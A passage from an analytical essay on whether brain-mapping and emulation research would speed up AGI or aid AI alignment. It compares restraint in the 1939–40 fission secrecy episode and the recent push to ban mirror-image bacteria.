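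He expects much more from a map of the steering subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that he thinks produce innate drives. The subsystem contains a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year, and at that rate 3,000 would take 300 years. A map alone can't identify the cells responsible for compassion, but it could help researchers choose which groups to study.

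In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne similarly argue that existing maps of mammalian brains omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that these structures could suggest how to design an AI system's rewards. Byrnes played some part in producing the essay, and both authors have ties to E11 Bio, so it gives his argument little independent support.

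The argument depends on Byrnes's disputed view that the cortex starts almost blank. If evolution built much of the cortex's wiring in advance, a map might give engineers a useful design. Cheaper mapping would also help everyone, including Flourish, which could compare many samples of cortex from trained and untrained animals. But the MICrONS map of mouse cortex hasn't yet had that effect.

Most emulation researchers have other reasons for their work. Jain and Lichtman (2026) hope that connectomes will reveal "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric disease. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) mentions studying how neurological diseases arise and how thinking develops. It also proposes using emulations to discover evolution's solutions to hard computational problems, which is capability research. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some people hope AI with a brain-like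 architecture would be easier to align. But their report deliberately leaves out ethical and social questions, so it doesn't compare that benefit with the risk of speeding up AGI.

### Where Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree

Byrnes agrees with the essay's main claim. He thinks an organisation whose goal is a true human emulation would probably do harm. He disagrees with Benson-Tilsen about connectomics, which he wants for another purpose.

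Part of that disagreement is about facts. Benson-Tilsen thinks a published connectome would probably make partial emulation significantly easier, while Byrnes thinks most of what a map could reveal about the cortex is already public. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that research on rewards will solve alignment, because it doesn't address how intelligence works and so can't explain what keeps a mind's values stable as it changes itself. Byrnes replies that people don't demand such an explanation before handing the world to their children. Benson-Tilsen answers that children already share our values because they are human, which nobody can assume about a newly designed mind.

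Benson-Tilsen puts the chance that AGI will take more than 20 years above half, while Byrnes puts it somewhat below half. Benson-Tilsen believes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly. Byrnes considers this very unlikely, since basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere.

Safety researchers have often accepted a little acceleration in return for a promised gain in safety, and Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both think the results have been bad. Benson-Tilsen compares the situation to a used-car lot, where there may be a good deal but a buyer who can't identify it should go elsewhere. Byrnes thinks this record justifies suspicion, but that each argument should still be examined. He thinks the weight given to the harm of speeding up AGI should be "high but not infinite".

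Benson-Tilsen argues, with an example he admits may be unfair, that shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years isn't worth a 0.1% better chance of solving alignment. At the earlier figure of 0.1 percentage points of risk per year, he is right, because losing two years would raise the risk by 0.2 points. But Byrnes expects a map of the hypothalamus to bring AGI forward by far less than that. If it did so by two days, the risk would rise by only about 0.0005 points. Even a 0.1% better chance of preventing a catastrophe with a 5% probability would lower the risk by 0.005 points, nearly ten times as much.

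### Choosing a mapping project

Benson-Tilsen objects to work that makes the brain's algorithms noticeably easier to copy, but not to neuroscience in general. He thinks ordinary research is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. The table applies both men's arguments to five kinds of project.

| Project | On Byrnes's arguments | On Benson-Tilsen's arguments |
|---|---|---|
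| Map the hypothalamus and brainstem | Among the most useful work available | Probably acceptable, though unlikely to help alignment much |
| Map the cortex | Acceptable, because it adds little to what people know | Doubtful, especially if the map is public |
| Measure how cortical synapses change during learning | Doubtful, because it could reveal the learning algorithm | Doubtful, for the same reason |
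| Emulate a worm or fly | Mostly harmless | Low risk for now, but the methods may work on larger brains |
| Emulate a person | Harmful by default | Harmful by default |

Suppose a microscopist who can label receptors in expanded brain tissue has three offers. One laboratory wants to map the hypothalamus of prairie voles, another a whole mouse brain, and a start-up wants to emulate a person. She should turn down the start-up unless she thinks it has a realistic chance of finishing before AGI arrives. The vole project is the safest of the three, and it may explain something about attachment even if it never helps align an AI system.

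The mouse project includes both the hypothalamus and the cortex, so its value depends on how the team does the work. She could ask whether the team would map the deep structures first and publish them while still proofreading the cortex. That order would give safety researchers a head start and do patients little harm, unless the team hoped to study a disease of the cortex. She should also ask whether anyone plans to record the same animals while they learn. A map with such recordings would be much closer to what Flourish wants, and she would then face the same decision as the head of the cortex laboratory did over her learning rule.

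## Two fields that held research back: nuclear fission and mirror life

The head of the cortex laboratory could keep her learning rule secret, but this would achieve little if another laboratory published it a year later. She would do more good if every laboratory likely to find it agreed to hold back. Nuclear physicists failed to reach such an agreement in 1939 but succeeded in 1940. Since 2024, biologists have pursued the more ambitious goal of ensuring that nobody ever creates a mirror-image bacterium.

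### Szilard's plan and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus, could make another nucleus release two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the number of reactions would keep doubling. After ten doublings there would be more than a thousand reactions, and after twenty more than a million.

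*Scientists with a secret*, historian Spencer Weart's 1976 account based on the physicists' papers and interviews, describes how Szilard tried to control the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting to make money. They also thought the reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He then heard that neutrons could split uranium, and on 26 January 1939 he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram, according to a note in Szilard's *Reminiscences*.

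Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first asked him to keep fission research secret. Fermi doubted that a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

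In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

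The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument he agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the journal to delay the papers. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

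Szilard and his friends then proposed a plan that protected physicists' credit for their discoveries. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date received but delay printing, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

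In early April Joliot replied that he would publish. He believed in openness between scientists, and his team expected nuclear power long before any bomb. If others published first, the team might not get the money to develop nuclear power. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more credible. An American press release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the French result.

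On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led scientists to alert the British and German governments, which began supporting uranium research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. A single refusal had defeated the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But besides being more optimistic than the others, Joliot had rivals who might publish before him.

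### Secrecy through the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. The US government's uranium committee left any censorship to the physicists. In February 1940 Szilard held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he later persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard saw that this was a lot to ask of a physicist who hadn't yet made his name, and suggested paying such people extra.

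In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons could turn the common form of uranium into a new element capable of fission. Turner hadn't realised that this element, later named plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They hadn't connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

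Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, found a way to stop such papers. After he argued for censorship, the academy's research council created a committee on publications, and Breit ran the part that dealt with uranium. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission, which his committee circulated by post for comment. It released the harmless ones and restricted the others to a small number of researchers, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. Within a few weeks this voluntary system covered all American fission research.

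Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but circumstances had changed. The German army was pursuing the defeated French, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit wrote on behalf of a national scientific body, whereas Szilard had been an unemployed refugee. Nearly all important American physics papers also went through one editor's office, so a few people could control what appeared. Breit's readers could also recognise a danger that an author had missed.

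The physicists continued their research, however. They kept the results from Germany while their own side used them to build a bomb. Their success is good evidence that scientists can keep information from an enemy in wartime, but not much evidence about whether they will give up dangerous work.

### The graphite measurement

The most famous claim about the secrecy is that it kept Germany from building a reactor. The kind of reactor both sides wanted needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get than the alternative, heavy water. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded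 that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and Germany went on to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports. Bothe sent neutrons through a sphere of graphite bricks and calculated the absorption as:

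σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ measures how readily an atom in the graphite absorbs a neutron, σₛ measures how readily it deflects one, N is the density of atoms, and L reflects how far neutrons travel before being absorbed. Bothe's result for σₐ was 9.2 millibarns (the millibarn is a unit for the probability of a nuclear reaction). To allow for impurities, he burned some of the graphite, measured the absorption in the ash, and subtracted the resulting 1.7. That left 7.5 for pure carbon, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could work only if the value was below 7.8. The true value for carbon is about 3.2.

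Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German project, later blamed air between the bricks. Park and colleagues reject this, because even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption. They point out that Bothe, like Fermi, used too low a value for σₛ. Bothe also missed most of the boron, a very strong neutron absorber, in his sample because it escaped as vapour when he burned the graphite. Fermi had been puzzled by missing boron in the same kind of test two weeks earlier. His 1940 figure of 3.0 was close to the truth, but probably only because of errors in his experiment.

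The Germans discovered the boron without American help when Wilhelm Hanle measured it in April 1941. The army acknowledged it in a February 1942 review but still rejected graphite, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. On corrected figures, the German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts of boron per million, compared with 1.4 for the graphite made for Fermi's first reactor. Much of the American graphite's purity came from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke for making steel.

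If the Germans had read Fermi's figure in 1940, they might have looked for boron a year sooner and given reactors a higher priority. But Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3, and even with proof that he was right, they would still have lacked the coke. The British, who also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, might have benefited from the figure too. Delaying Turner's paper didn't keep his idea from Germany, because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed something similar in Berlin that July.

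MIRI's *New report* (2015) judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. That is plausible, but the graphite story exaggerates the effect. The silence also helped convince Soviet physicists that the United States was working on a bomb, after their published discovery about fission drew no American response, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog.

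### Why a mirror bacterium could be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. Molecules often have to fit together to work. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand.

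Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA. The body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. It couldn't evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once. But a laboratory might eventually build one.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains why mirror bacteria might escape immune defences. Immune cells normally cut a microbe's proteins into fragments and display them, which helps the body produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria that got in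 the same way might multiply.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using many nutrients, because those nutrients have a handedness too. But some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions should be able to do the same. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

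The evidence about single mirror molecules is much better than the evidence about a whole mirror organism. Nobody has ever observed such an organism, and the decisive experiment would require making one. IFLScience reports that Michael Kay, one of the co-authors, said there wasn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers raised the possibility that reversed molecules would also make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The 2024 paper partly answers this by arguing that a microbe the immune system barely resists may not need special means of infection.

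### The scientists who gave up the goal

The paper had 38 authors in nine countries and came with a 299-page technical report. Most of the authors doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had hoped to create them one day. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the dangers. Scientists who argue against their own plans deserve more trust than people who give up nothing. But these scientists gave up a goal that was at least a decade away, and they could continue most of their other research.

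They recommended banning attempts to create a mirror organism, even one designed to survive only in a laboratory, because someone else could remove its safeguards. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine, and wanted most research on building ordinary cells from non-living parts to continue.

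Some scientists thought the alarm was premature or too broad. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared early restrictions to banning the transistor over worries about cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror molecules. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years for when a mirror organism might be possible, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives 10 to 30 years.

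An early ban on the organism alone has very little downside, so uncertainty about timing is a weak objection to it. The critics have a better case against restricting the components. For example, a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make some drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell.

Permitted research can also bring mirror life closer. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that earlier in 2026, scientists at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, built a synthetic cell called SpudCell from non-living chemicals. It copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. SpudCell isn't alive or mirror-image, but a method that could build a living bacterium from ordinary parts should also work with mirror-image parts.

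### Meetings, funders and governments

Scientists discussed what to do at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and the risks of mirror molecules low, according to the United Nations University. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

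The United States has gone further. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy generally allows work done only on computers, and stopping privately funded research would require further legislation. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion about what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

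No binding global ban on mirror life exists. In a strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the research organisation RAND warns that someone may still try to create it if they reject the evidence, think they can control the organism or want a weapon. RAND recommends early cooperation with China and considers secrecy infeasible and destabilising. Szilard wanted secrecy because he aimed to deny Germany information, whereas a ban on mirror life needs countries to trust that their rivals aren't making it.

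The restraint has held so far, but nobody could have made a mirror bacterium yet. It will be harder to maintain when a laboratory has all the parts and thinks it can build one safely.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares the two cases with research on how the cortex learns, which is the brain research most likely to help AI developers.

| | Fission, 1939–40 | Mirror life | Cortical learning |
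|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do the work | A few laboratories | Few today, with skills spreading | Many laboratories, as well as companies |
| Line between safe and dangerous steps | Visible to a few experts | Clear for the organism, disputed for its parts | Mostly unclear |
| Agreement on the danger | Weak until mid-1940 | Strong among specialists | Weak |
| Money behind the work | Little at first | Little for the organism itself | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
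| Benefits given up | Prompt credit and open criticism | Few | Medical knowledge, and perhaps an earlier AGI |
| Ability to notice a breach | Good for publications, poor for secret work | Uncertain | Poor inside companies |

In early 1939 only Paris and Columbia were doing the key neutron experiments, and the physicists still couldn't agree to withhold their results. Many more laboratories study cortical learning, so at least one is far more likely to refuse such an agreement or break it. Neuroscientists can also post papers online without going through an editor, so asking journal editors to hold papers back, as Breit did, wouldn't be enough.

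A limit on research is easiest to enforce when people can recognise a violation. Scientists could recognise a mirror bacterium if someone made one, even if they disagree about the earlier steps. The danger of a learning rule depends on whether it improves an artificial network, and its discoverer may never have tested that. The head of the cortex laboratory has one clear warning sign, which is a rule that lets a large network learn a second task without forgetting the first. But someone else could test the rule in a network after she has published the biology.

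The physicists agreed on secrecy only when Germany was winning the war. Analysis persuaded the biologists before anyone was harmed, which is encouraging for people who hope to persuade neuroscientists. But people who have studied the risk from AI still disagree widely about its size, and some who take it seriously don't think a later AGI would be safer.

Money makes restraint harder because it gives people a reason to continue even if they see the danger. Joliot's team worried about funding for nuclear power before there was a nuclear industry. No large business depends on mirror bacteria, and chemists can make mirror drugs without them. But investors are already paying Flourish to look for the brain's algorithm, and a patient who needs a treatment based on how memories form depends on research that has no harmless substitute.

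Some breaches are easier to notice than others. The neptunium paper drew protests because other physicists could read it. For mirror life, Adamala and colleagues suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of mirror DNA's building blocks, but RAND warns that there are few reliable early signs. If a company used a secret learning rule, the only visible sign might be that its model remembered old skills unusually well, and rivals could explain that in several ways.

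### Where the comparison fails

AI companies may already have everything they need to use a new learning algorithm. Once the algorithm is public, it can't be withdrawn, and a programmer could copy it in a few lines and test it on computers the company already owns. By contrast, a German physicist who knew the correct figure for carbon would still have needed clean coke, furnaces and tons of graphite. Someone who knows how to make a mirror bacterium will still need years of difficult chemistry, which gives governments several chances to intervene.

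Companies are also paying to find the rule, so universities can't stop the search by themselves. Suppose ten university laboratories would each take 50 years on average to discover it, with the same chance of success every year. The first of them would then find it after about five years on average. If a company that would also take five years on average joins the search, the average wait falls to two and a half years. If all ten laboratories then agreed to stop, the wait would rise back to five years, whereas without the company nobody would find the rule at all. These numbers are illustrative, and the company might take longer without university papers to read. Its discovery might also stay secret for a while, which would slow its competitors.

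Szilard also knew he wanted to keep results from Germany, and his plan still let friendly laboratories read one another's work. A neuroscientist who shares a finding with other universities can't exclude AI companies in the same way, because some of the people who read it may work for one next year.

In another respect, restraint is more promising for brain research than for mirror life. A single mirror bacterium might cause irreversible harm, so a ban could fail even if 99 of 100 laboratories obeyed it. Publishing one learning rule would probably bring AGI forward by only weeks or months, if at all. The head of the cortex laboratory could therefore gain some useful time by withholding a finding even if other laboratories refused to join her, unless they were about to publish the same thing.
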